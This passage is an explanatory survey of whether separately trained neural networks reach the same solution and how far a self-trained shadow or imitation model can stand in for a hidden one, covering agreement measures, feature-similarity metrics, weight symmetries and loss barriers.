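# Do separately trained neural networks reach the same solution, and can one stand in for a hidden model?

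## What a stand-in model is, and four ways it can resemble the hidden one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, that are set by training on examples. Hospitals, shops and software companies run many networks that outsiders can query but cannot inspect. Someone who wants to know more about such a hidden network, such as whether a certain patient's record was in its training data, often studies a stand-in, which is a network they train themselves on similar data or on the hidden network's answers. How much they can learn this way depends on how closely the two networks resemble each other. Networks trained separately on similar data usually score about equally well on the same test. Some of their other properties also match, but many can differ.

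### Training, and why two runs of one recipe differ

In the simplest networks, neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias (which also counts as a weight), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Each layer uses the previous layer's activations as its inputs, and the last layer outputs the answer, which in a classifier is a probability for each class.

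Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the program computes, for every weight, how fast the loss on a batch of training examples would rise if that weight grew a little. These slopes form the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the program moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The starting weights, which are normally random, are called the initialization, and the path from them to the final weights is called the trajectory.

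The data order is also random, because the program shuffles the examples before it splits them into batches. Many training recipes also crop or flip images at random, or switch off random neurons during a step (dropout). A pseudorandom generator makes all these random choices, starting from a number called the seed. With the same code, data and seed, a run should give the same network every time, and *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes this happening when initialization, data order and image changes all have fixed seeds. Runs on graphics processors can still differ, because these processors may add up a long sum in a varying order, which changes the rounding in the last digits. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with everything else held fixed had different weights within 100 steps on a graphics processor,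 but still had identical weights after 10,000 steps on an ordinary processor.

Such tiny differences matter because training amplifies them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then repeated the run after changing a single initial weight by the smallest step the number format allows. After three passes through the data, one network was 41 percent accurate and the other 31 percent. Both ended near 90 percent, but over many such runs this one change produced roughly as much variation as changing every source of chance at once. The effects of the sources therefore do not simply add up, and removing one source does little to reduce the variation. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier work.

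The same recipe, meaning an architecture, a dataset and a list of settings, can produce different networks. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls training path-independent if it reaches roughly the same outcome regardless of initialization and data order. The term is useful only if the outcome is specified, because separate runs can reach roughly the same score with different weights.

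### Target, shadow and imitation models

The target model is the hidden model that one wants to learn about or imitate. For example, a hospital might train a network to suggest drug doses for patients with a certain disease and let other clinics query it. An outsider who can establish that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) use a similar case in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* to explain why membership alone can be sensitive.

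A stand-in model is any model used in place of the target. Shokri and colleagues introduced one kind, called shadow models. In the hospital example, a privacy auditor collects the records of other patients and trains several networks on them, using the target's architecture and training method. The auditor knows which records each shadow model trained on, and can study how a network's answers on those records differ from its answers on the rest. The auditor hopes that the target's answers differ in the same way. The method does not require knowing the target's architecture. Shokri and colleagues didn't know it when they tested commercial training services run by Google and Amazon, so they used the service that trained the target to train the shadow models too.

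The auditor almost never has the target's seed. Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023) note in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* that many training scripts set no seed, and that the hardware may prevent even a published seed from reproducing the run.

To build an imitation model, a developer sends the target many questions, records its answers and trains a new model to give the same ones. The developer doesn't need the target's data or architecture. This has become ordinary commercial practice. A Reuters review found Chinese developers training smaller models on the output of American ones, as reported in News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026). *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint that rivals learned from its Claude models through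 millions of queries.

### Same answers without the same features

A stand-in can resemble the hidden model in its answers, its internal features, its weights (ignoring differences due to symmetries), and its parameter gradients. Networks with two hidden neurons are enough to show that each kind of resemblance can hold without the next.

Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Equally accurate models can still disagree, because two classifiers that are each 90 percent accurate may get different images wrong. Pairs of the networks that Summers and Dinneen trained disagreed on about 10.7 percent of the test images. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty training runs of language models across five sizes. Runs of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy, yet their agreement on multiple-choice answers settled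 at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Suppose that the answers do match. The features, that is, the patterns of activation inside the network, can still differ. Consider the XOR task, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Here are two networks that solve it:

- Network A: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂
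- Network B: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ + h₂

| Input | Activations in A | Activations in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Network A has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Network B has different activations for those two inputs but the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No reordering, rotation or stretching turns one set of features into the other. The networks' agreement also does not always hold outside the task. On the input (2, 0), for example, A outputs 0 and B outputs 2. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) similarly warn that high agreement between networks of ordinary size may only reflect a test set full of easy inputs.

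Gradient descent does find such different solutions. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR and obtained six distinct solutions. These fell into two families, and the features of one family were nearly uncorrelated with those of the other. They also constructed larger networks that compute the same function on every input but have nearly uncorrelated features. One step in the construction is adding a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, which changes the pattern of activations but not the output.

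Standard classifiers and language models score each class by the inner product of a feature vector, taken from the last hidden layer, with a vector for that class. By a known theorem, if two such models give identical probabilities on all inputs, their features are the same up to an invertible linear map. The theorem assumes that the features and the class vectors fill the whole feature space, which rules out idle extra neurons. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly identical probabilities are not enough. The proof uses two models that arrange the classes differently in space but favor the same class on every input. Lengthening all the class vectors brings both models closer to certainty, so their probabilities become arbitrarily close while their features stay the same as before. Nielsen and colleagues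 saw something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10, though in synthetic tests wider networks had more similar features.

Two networks can also have the same features and give different answers, because their last layers can combine those features differently. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows this for two-layer linear networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, but it defines the terms differently. It treats two sets of features as similar if they preserve the same information about the input, and it defines function as what one could compute from them. Someone studying a hidden model needs to know the answers the model actually gives, so the result of Braun and colleagues is the relevant one.

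### Same features without the same weights

Two networks can have matching features, and even identical activations on all the available data, but still have different weights. For example, if one pixel is black, with the value zero, in every training image, the slope of the loss is always zero for any weight attached to that pixel. The weight then keeps its random initial value unless the training method also shrinks all weights.

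Most of the raw difference between two sets of weights has a less interesting cause. A weight symmetry is a change of weights that leaves the network's function unchanged, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue many of them. Three matter most here:

- Permutation: reorder the neurons of a hidden layer and carry their incoming and outgoing weights along.
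- Positive scaling: multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by some c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c. This works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z).
- Sign flip: where the nonlinear function is tanh, reverse the sign of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. This works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change a network's output if the weights are reordered to match. Write a two-layer network without biases as W₂σ(W₁x), where σ applies the same nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and let P be the matrix that reorders the neurons. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the reordered network as W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x). Because σ treats all neurons alike, P can move outside it, and PᵀP cancels, leaving the original network. *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) counts 2ᴺ × N!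 equivalent weight settings for a layer of N tanh neurons, or about 3.7 billion for ten neurons. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow even more changes that preserve the output. Their attention layers multiply pairs of weight matrices, so one matrix in a pair can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the other is multiplied by its inverse.

Network A shows what this does to a comparison of weights. List each neuron's two incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weight, one neuron after the other:

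- Original: (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, −1, −2)
- Neurons swapped: (1, 1, −1, −2, 1, 1, 0, 1)

The output was h₁ − 2h₂ and is now −2h₂ + h₁, so it is unchanged for every input. The cosine is the usual measure of whether two such lists of weights point the same way. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. Here the inner product is 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0, so swapping the neurons has taken the cosine from 1 to 0. Other weights could give a different value. In a large network, two unrelated lists of random numbers would also have a cosine near zero, so anyone comparing raw weights could mistake a reordered copy for an unrelated network.

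Nothing makes separate training runs put their neurons in the same order. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) shows two small networks trained to tell the inside of an ellipse from the outside. Both reach an accuracy of about 0.99, but neurons with the same number correspond to different lines in the plane. Neuron matching removes differences in ordering by rearranging one network's neurons to bring them as close as possible to the other's. Whatever difference remains is a real difference between the solutions. Reordering neurons along with their connections doesn't change a network's outputs, so no set of queries can reveal the order of the target's neurons.

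### Same weights without the same gradients

The parameter gradient of an example is the direction in weight space in which the loss on that example rises fastest. Two networks with identical weights have identical parameter gradients, but networks that are identical only up to symmetry may not. Reordering the neurons reorders the gradient in the same way, and neuron matching undoes both. Scaling is a harder problem. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and bias in Network A by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network's output stays the same on every input. But on the input (1, 1), the slopes of the output with respect to that neuron's incoming weights and bias fall from 1 to 0.1, and the slope for its outgoing weight rises from 2 to 20. The cosine between the full gradients of the original and rescaled networks is 0.59.

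Training recipes that penalize large weights reduce this freedom, because for a given function, the sum of a neuron's squared weights is smallest when its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. Theiss and colleagues prove a related result, that under certain conditions features are unique if one always picks the smallest weights. Even without rescaling, networks with close weights can have quite different gradients. For example, if the second neuron's bias is −1.01 in one copy of Network A and −0.99 in another, the outputs on the input (1, 0) are 1 and 0.98. But the second neuron is off in the first copy and barely on in the other, where it adds large slopes, and the cosine between the gradients is 0.52. Gradients therefore have to be compared separately, either directly or through the tangent kernel, which takes inner products of gradients within one network and so does not depend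 on how the neurons are numbered.

### What each use needs

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes several attacks on the confidentiality of a model or its data. Model extraction, which includes imitation, targets the model itself. According to NIST, it can produce a model with similar performance but not an exact copy. Attackers use membership inference to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, and data reconstruction to recover the record itself.

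These attacks require very different things of a stand-in. The third output of an image classifier is the probability of the third class in the target and in every shadow model, so a membership test on outputs can compare them directly. Neurons in internal layers have no such common numbering, and Cretu and colleagues found that mismatched neurons can reduce a test on those layers to guessing. Reconstruction is usually the most demanding. One attack, by Balle and colleagues, uses shadow models to learn how a missing training record shows up in the weights. It assumes that the attacker knows all the other records, and it fails if the shadow models start from a different initialization than the target. Exceptions include a method by Haim and colleagues, described by NIST, which works from the trained network's weights and theory about where gradient descent ends up.

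| Use | What the stand-in needs to share with the target | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Answers, on the inputs that matter to the user | Agreement on easy inputs may not extend to unusual ones |
| Membership test on outputs | Similar answers, and a similar difference between training records and others | The shadow models' data or training method may differ from the target's |
| Membership test on internal layers | Similar features in matching neurons | Separate runs number their neurons differently |
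| Reconstruction from weights | In most methods, a known starting point: the target's initialization or a shared base, meaning a trained model from which both were fine-tuned | Outsiders seldom know the initialization |

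## Comparing the answers and internal features of separate runs

Anyone who can query two models can measure their agreement, but the figure means little without the models' accuracy. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 95 percent of a test set. Their agreement could be anything from 90 to 100 percent:

- 100 percent if they make exactly the same mistakes
- 95 percent if they fail on the same inputs but always give different wrong answers
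- 90 percent if they never fail on the same input
- about 90 percent if their errors are independent, because both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of inputs, and the few inputs that both get wrong add almost nothing

Two classifiers that are each 95 percent accurate would agree on about 90 percent of inputs even if their errors were unrelated, so 90 percent agreement doesn't show that they closely resemble each other. Agreement above 95 percent would be more informative, because both can be right on at most 95 percent of inputs and any agreement beyond that must come from identical wrong answers.

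### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for chance agreement. It equals (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where the expected agreement depends only on how often each model gives each answer. Van der Wal and colleagues used it to compare their language models. Kappa corrects for agreement due to guessing, but not for agreement that arises because both models are accurate. With ten equally common classes, the expected agreement is 10 percent. Two classifiers that are each 95 percent accurate and make independent errors agree about 90 percent of the time, so their kappa is (0.90 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.89.

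*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) corrects for accuracy by dividing the share of inputs on which two models disagree by the error rate. Identical models score 0. If two models of accuracy a make independent errors and their wrong answers rarely match, they disagree on a share 1 − a² of inputs, so their score is (1 − a²)/(1 − a) = 1 + a. For the two classifiers above, that is 1.95. A score well below 1 + a means the models share many of their mistakes.

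### Separate runs of image classifiers

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They trained these on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. They tested both groups on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The last two columns below are calculated from their averages.

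| Models and test set | Accuracy | Pairs disagree on | Disagreement ÷ error rate | Same score with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 0.66 | 1.76 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | 0.69 | 1.26 |
| BiT from a shared base, ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | 0.46 | 1.86 |
| BiT from a shared base, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | 0.53 | 1.52 |

Two separately trained ResNets give the same answer on 84 percent of ImageNet photographs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 58 percent. Each network is right on 75.9 percent, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 8 percent of photographs, which is about a third of each network's errors.

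On ObjectNet the disagreement triples. Much of the rise comes from the networks making more errors, and dividing the disagreement by the error rate removes nearly all of it. But independent errors would also give a lower ratio on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, so the runs are closer to independence on ObjectNet. The choice of classes also matters, because the ResNets already disagreed on 24.5 percent of the ImageNet photographs from the 113 classes that ObjectNet covers.

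The BiT networks agree with each other more than the ResNets do on both test sets, even after the correction. Their shared base is a likely reason, but BiT is also larger and was trained on more data, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Across the ResNet runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on distorted ones. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy) on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly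 different calibration on a fifth. A stand-in can therefore match the hidden model's test score and still behave differently from it on unusual inputs.

### A shared order of learning

Networks also tend to learn the same examples first. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and recorded which images each network classified correctly at each stage of training. At every stage, most images were classified correctly by nearly all of the networks or by nearly none. If the networks had learned independently, most images would have been classified correctly by some networks and incorrectly by others.

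Hacohen and colleagues then scored each image by the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over training, so images learned early scored high. The scores from two separate groups of 13 ResNets correlated at 0.99. Between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with almost twice the error rate, the correlation was 0.87. ResNet-50 first learned the images AlexNet could learn, and then harder ones. Networks trained on different random parts of one training set also learned to classify the images in a shared test set in nearly the same order. This is encouraging for an auditor, who usually has to train shadow models on different records from the target's.

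The 0.99 applies to groups of networks, though. Averaging over 13 networks removes most of their individual differences, so two groups can match almost perfectly while two single networks disagree on one photograph in six.

The shared order also depends on the data. It disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues trained networks to separate two overlapping clouds of random points, and when they shuffled the labels of real photographs so that networks could only memorize them. A shadow model may therefore be a better guide to which ordinary examples the target learns early than to how it memorizes odd ones. The order depends on the type of model too. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in a rather different order from neural networks, with a correlation of 0.35.

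Fort and colleagues conclude that different initializations lead to very different functions. This seems to contradict Hacohen and colleagues, but the two groups use different baselines. Hacohen and colleagues compare separate runs with imaginary classifiers whose errors are independent, and by that standard the runs are alike. Fort and colleagues compare separate runs with checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points of one run. They also made variants of a finished network, for example by switching off random neurons or moving its weights in a random direction. At a given accuracy, these variants differed less from the original than a separately initialized network did, and the gap grew with harder tasks and stronger networks. The figures from D'Amour and colleagues are consistent with both studies, since their ResNets share far more errors than chance would produce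 but still disagree often.

### Separate runs of language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Comparing all these probabilities reveals more than comparing only the top answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all tokens s of p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)), where p and q are the two models' probabilities. It is zero only if the models give identical probabilities.

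Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured it between runs from the PolyPythias collection, with five seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The divergence went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every run gave all tokens nearly equal probability, and little changed.
2. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs quickly became more alike. They were learning how common each token is and still ignored the context.
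3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they moved sharply apart as they began to use context, each in its own way.
4. After that they slowly became more alike again. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

The models' predictions improved throughout, so in the third phase the runs moved closer to the data but further from one another. Agreement on multiple-choice answers followed a similar course. Van der Wal and colleagues found that kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Meanwhile, each model's answers kept getting closer to its own final ones, so the models were not all settling on the same answers.

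Runs also differ more on some words than on others. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs converge well on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the runs ended training further apart than they began. A stand-in therefore predicts a hidden model's probabilities for rare words less accurately than average figures suggest.

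To judge whether a divergence is large, we need to compare it with the divergences between other pairs of models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated the divergence for many kinds of pairs on the same 10,000 texts, in bits per byte of text.

| Pair of models | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
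|---|---|
| One run, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Same recipe, different seeds (410 million weights) | about 0.1 |
| Same family, different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pair across all model types | 2.2 (median) |

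By this measure, two models trained from the same recipe with different seeds are closer to each other than a typical model is to its fine-tuned version. This is consistent with the BiT result, which compares several fine-tuned versions of one base with each other, not with the base. The rows also come from different models. The seed figure covers only one, fairly small model size, and Kishino and colleagues left out two of its nine seeds because their loss spiked during training. A divergence of 0.1 bits per byte adds up to almost 100 bits over a text of 972 bytes, the average length in the sample.

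Separate runs do not always score alike. The two excluded seeds were the only outliers that van der Wal and colleagues found among their fifty runs. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found three failures among eight runs of a small transformer that differed only in initialization and data order. Five runs reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, but the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. In the early layers of the failed models, activations varied along far fewer directions. The failed models also looked easier to interpret by one of Oskin's measures, so a researcher who chose a stand-in for its clear internal structure could pick a failed one. Oskin therefore separated the runs by quality before measuring anything else. With only one stand-in, an auditor could not tell whether an odd result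 came from the recipe or from a failed run.

### Four measures of feature similarity

To compare features, a researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and records the activations in a chosen layer. This gives one table per network, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The order of neurons is arbitrary, so comparing the tables cell by cell would be pointless. Each measure therefore ignores differences that certain transformations of a table can remove, and a measure that allows more transformations is more lenient. All four measures below first subtract each neuron's average activation.

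- **One-to-one neuron matching** computes the correlation of every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, then picks the pairing with the highest total. It ignores the order of the neurons and the scale of each neuron's activations.
- **Canonical correlation** looks for a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is often the average of these correlations. It ignores every invertible linear map, including ones that stretch some directions and shrink others.
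- **Procrustes distance** rotates or reflects one network's activations until they lie as close as possible to the other's, and measures the distance that remains. It ignores rotations and reflections, and also overall scale if both tables start at the same size.
- **Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares relations between inputs instead of neurons. In its linear form, it takes the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives one table of similarities per network, and then computes the cosine between the two tables. For activation tables X and Y this equals ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It ignores rotations, reflections and overall scale.

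Two small cases show how much the choice matters. The first is the pair of XOR networks, A and B, which give the same answers on four inputs but have different features. The second is a pair of imaginary layers with eleven uncorrelated neurons each. One neuron, with variance 100, behaves identically in both layers. The other ten each have variance 1 and are unrelated to anything in the other layer. The Procrustes figures are cosines after the best rotation, so 1 means a perfect match on every row.

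| Measure | XOR networks A and B | One strong shared neuron, ten weak unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron matching (average correlation) | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Canonical correlation (average) | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Procrustes | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| CKA | 0.04 | 0.999 |

Of the measures compared, canonical correlation gives the XOR networks the highest similarity. Each network computes its output as a weighted sum of its hidden neurons, and the outputs match, so the first correlation is 1. The second is 0. Any two networks that compute the same non-constant output as a weighted sum of their last hidden layer will have a first correlation of 1, however much those layers differ otherwise.

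In the second case, CKA rates the layers as almost identical because it weights each direction by the square of its variance, so the strong neuron counts 10,000 times as much as each weak one. But recognizing a rare class could depend on the weak neurons, and the two networks would then treat that class quite differently. A high CKA score may therefore show only that the dominant directions match.

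Layer size can also inflate a similarity score. If a layer has as many neurons as there are test inputs, and the neurons' activations are linearly independent, then weighted sums of those activations can reproduce any pattern of values across the inputs, so canonical correlation will be perfect even between unrelated networks. A sound comparison uses many more inputs than neurons and reports the scores of untrained networks for reference.

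### How similar the features of separate runs are

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet from different initializations. All four were between 58.6 and 58.9 percent accurate. When they matched the neurons of two of these networks, many in the first layer had nearly perfect counterparts. The share of neurons with no counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 rose from 17 percent in the first layer to 37 percent in the second, 63 percent in the third and 92 percent in the fourth, then fell to 75 percent in the fifth.

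Two networks can represent the same feature even when a neuron in one has no counterpart in the other. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent faces where another uses five, leaving one neuron unmatched. They tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network. On average, about five neurons were enough in the first layer, and two or three in the second. In the deeper layers, even sums that could use any number of neurons predicted poorly. They could not say whether the features differed or their fitting method had failed.

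Canonical correlation can find features that are spread over many neurons. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, noticed that many of the correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had settled. They concluded that the directions with these unstable correlations were mostly noise, so they gave more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity. By this measure, networks trained on real CIFAR-10 labels had similar features in the early layers and more varied ones later. Networks trained on random labels were just as similar in the early layers, but in the later layers they differed from each other as much as from the networks trained on real labels.

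Morcos and colleagues also found that wider networks had more similar features than narrow ones. Because width can distort the measure, they compared 128 random neurons from each network, which if anything should have made the wide ones look more different. They also trained 200 networks of one architecture with various initializations and learning rates (the size of each training step). All the networks reached a similar training loss, but they fell into five clusters according to learning rate. An earlier experiment that tested how well networks perform after neurons are removed had found almost the same clusters, so they are unlikely to be an artifact of canonical correlation. A shadow model with the right architecture but the wrong learning rate could therefore belong to a different cluster from the target.

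Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained four convolutional architectures on ImageNet and compared separate runs using three increasingly strict measures. The first allowed any linear map between the networks, the second only rotations and reflections (Procrustes), and the third only a reordering of neurons. Procrustes scores were nearly as high as those for an arbitrary linear map. Reordering scores were lower but still well above those for untrained networks. Similarity was greatest in the early layers under all three measures. Training raised the Procrustes score by an average of 145 percent in the first half of the layers and 494 percent in the second half, so part of the early similarity comes from the architecture.

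Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons matter, or only the space they span together. After a random rotation of one network's activations, the reordering scores for the architecture VGG19 fell from 0.29–0.80 across layers to 0.17–0.56. A rotation mixes the neurons but keeps all the information in a layer, so the drop means that separate runs partly agree on what single neurons respond to. This partial agreement is compatible with the poor matches that Li and colleagues found in deep layers, where Kapoor and colleagues also found their lowest scores.

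Language models with similar scores can also have different internal features. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four models of one architecture on the same text, after first training three of them on different symbolic exercises. All four ended with a perplexity between 11.07 and 11.18. Measured by CKA, the middle layers of the model that began with logical derivations differed clearly from those of the model that had no exercises. The model that began with derivations also averaged 87.4 percent on a set of basic language tasks, while a model with the same perplexity that began with bracket patterns averaged 80.3 percent.

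### Do models converge on one representation?

Some researchers think these differences will shrink as models improve. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as models grow larger and solve more tasks, they converge toward one shared representation of reality, whatever their architecture and whether they learn from images or text. If it is right, researchers could learn something about a model's features by studying almost any other strong model.

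Several of the results above fit this hypothesis. Wider image classifiers have more similar features, and larger language models converge faster late in training. The hypothesis is also intuitive, because models that predicted the same data perfectly would all give the same probabilities. But probabilities are outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical outputs do not guarantee similar features.

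Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all of the similarity between runs appears within the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levels off. They conclude that the similarity comes mainly from the architecture and the statistics of the images, and less from having solved the task. They also found that deeper layers diverge on unfamiliar images, and that the divergence grows as the images become less familiar. These results count against the explanation that networks converge because they solve the same task. However, the networks were modest in size and learned only to classify photographs, so the results cannot show what happens in much larger models.

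*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compared attention in 67 language models from many different developers, with up to 117 billion parameters. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token affects a transformer's processing of the current one. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the tokens. With all of a model's heads combined, the attention that each token received had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models. The correlation with the consensus on a different document was only 0.02, so the agreement depended on the particular text.

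The models differed much more in how they divided this work among their heads. Within a model, each head's share of the total attention hardly changed from one set of documents to another. But between models of different architectures, the distribution of these shares over the layers had a correlation of only 0.37.

The agreement on tokens may not require a shared representation. Maiorca and colleagues prove that if two models give nearly the same next-token probabilities, and those probabilities vary smoothly with the input, then small changes to the input must affect both models similarly. They also found that attention roughly tracks a model's sensitivity to such changes, and that models with closer predictions had more similar attention. A stand-in that predicts text much as a hidden model does could therefore indicate which words in a document the hidden model relies on, but not which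 of its attention heads are responsible.

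## Comparing final weights after matching the neurons

A network's weights determine its features and answers, so two networks with equal weights match in both. The simplest way to compare two networks' weights is to take the raw cosine between them. For separate runs, this is almost always near zero, which could mean that the runs found unrelated solutions or only that their neurons are in a different order.

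### What cosine to expect by chance

The cosine between two lists of d independent random numbers that average zero is typically about 1/√d in size, or about 0.00003 for a billion weights. When each list is scaled to length 1, the cosine is the sum of d products, each about 1/d in size and as likely to be negative as positive. Such a sum is typically about √d times the size of one term, which gives √d × 1/d = 1/√d.

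*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.0004 between two language models of roughly that size trained from different seeds. This is about 13 times the chance level, but a small shared average could produce it. If the average weight in both networks were 2 percent of the weights' spread, the expected cosine would be 0.02² = 0.0004, even if the networks had nothing else in common. Normalization layers contribute to such a shared average because their scaling factors usually start at 1 in every run.

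The chance level is higher for small layers. The first layer of VGG16, an older image classifier, has 1,728 weights, so unrelated networks typically have a cosine of about 0.024 in that layer, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.03 would be close to chance there, but about a thousand times the chance level in a model with a billion weights.

### The loss barrier

The cosine compares two sets of weights without running either network. Another common test runs the networks that lie between them. For a number λ between 0 and 1, multiply each weight of network A by λ and the weight in the same position of network B by 1 − λ, and add the two. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the result moves in a straight line from B to A. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along the way:

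B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ of { L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)] }

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights and L is the loss. The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed at a constant rate from θ_A to θ_B. Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero. Some researchers use the error rate instead of the loss, which gives a barrier in percentage points.

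A high barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. Network A, the XOR network with outputs h₁ − 2h₂, has zero error, and so does the copy with its two neurons swapped. Halfway between them, both neurons have incoming weights of 1, a bias of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of −0.5. That network outputs −0.5 instead of 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and −1.5 instead of 0 for (1, 1). Its mean squared error is 1.69, which is also the barrier because both endpoints have zero error. A network that always outputs 0 has an error of only 0.5.

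### Matching the neurons

Weight matching looks for the order of B's neurons that brings its weights as close as possible to A's. For a single hidden layer it works as follows:

1. Describe each neuron by its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights.
2. Take the inner product of every neuron in A with every neuron in B.
3. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total.
4. Reorder B's neurons to follow that pairing, and move their connections with them.

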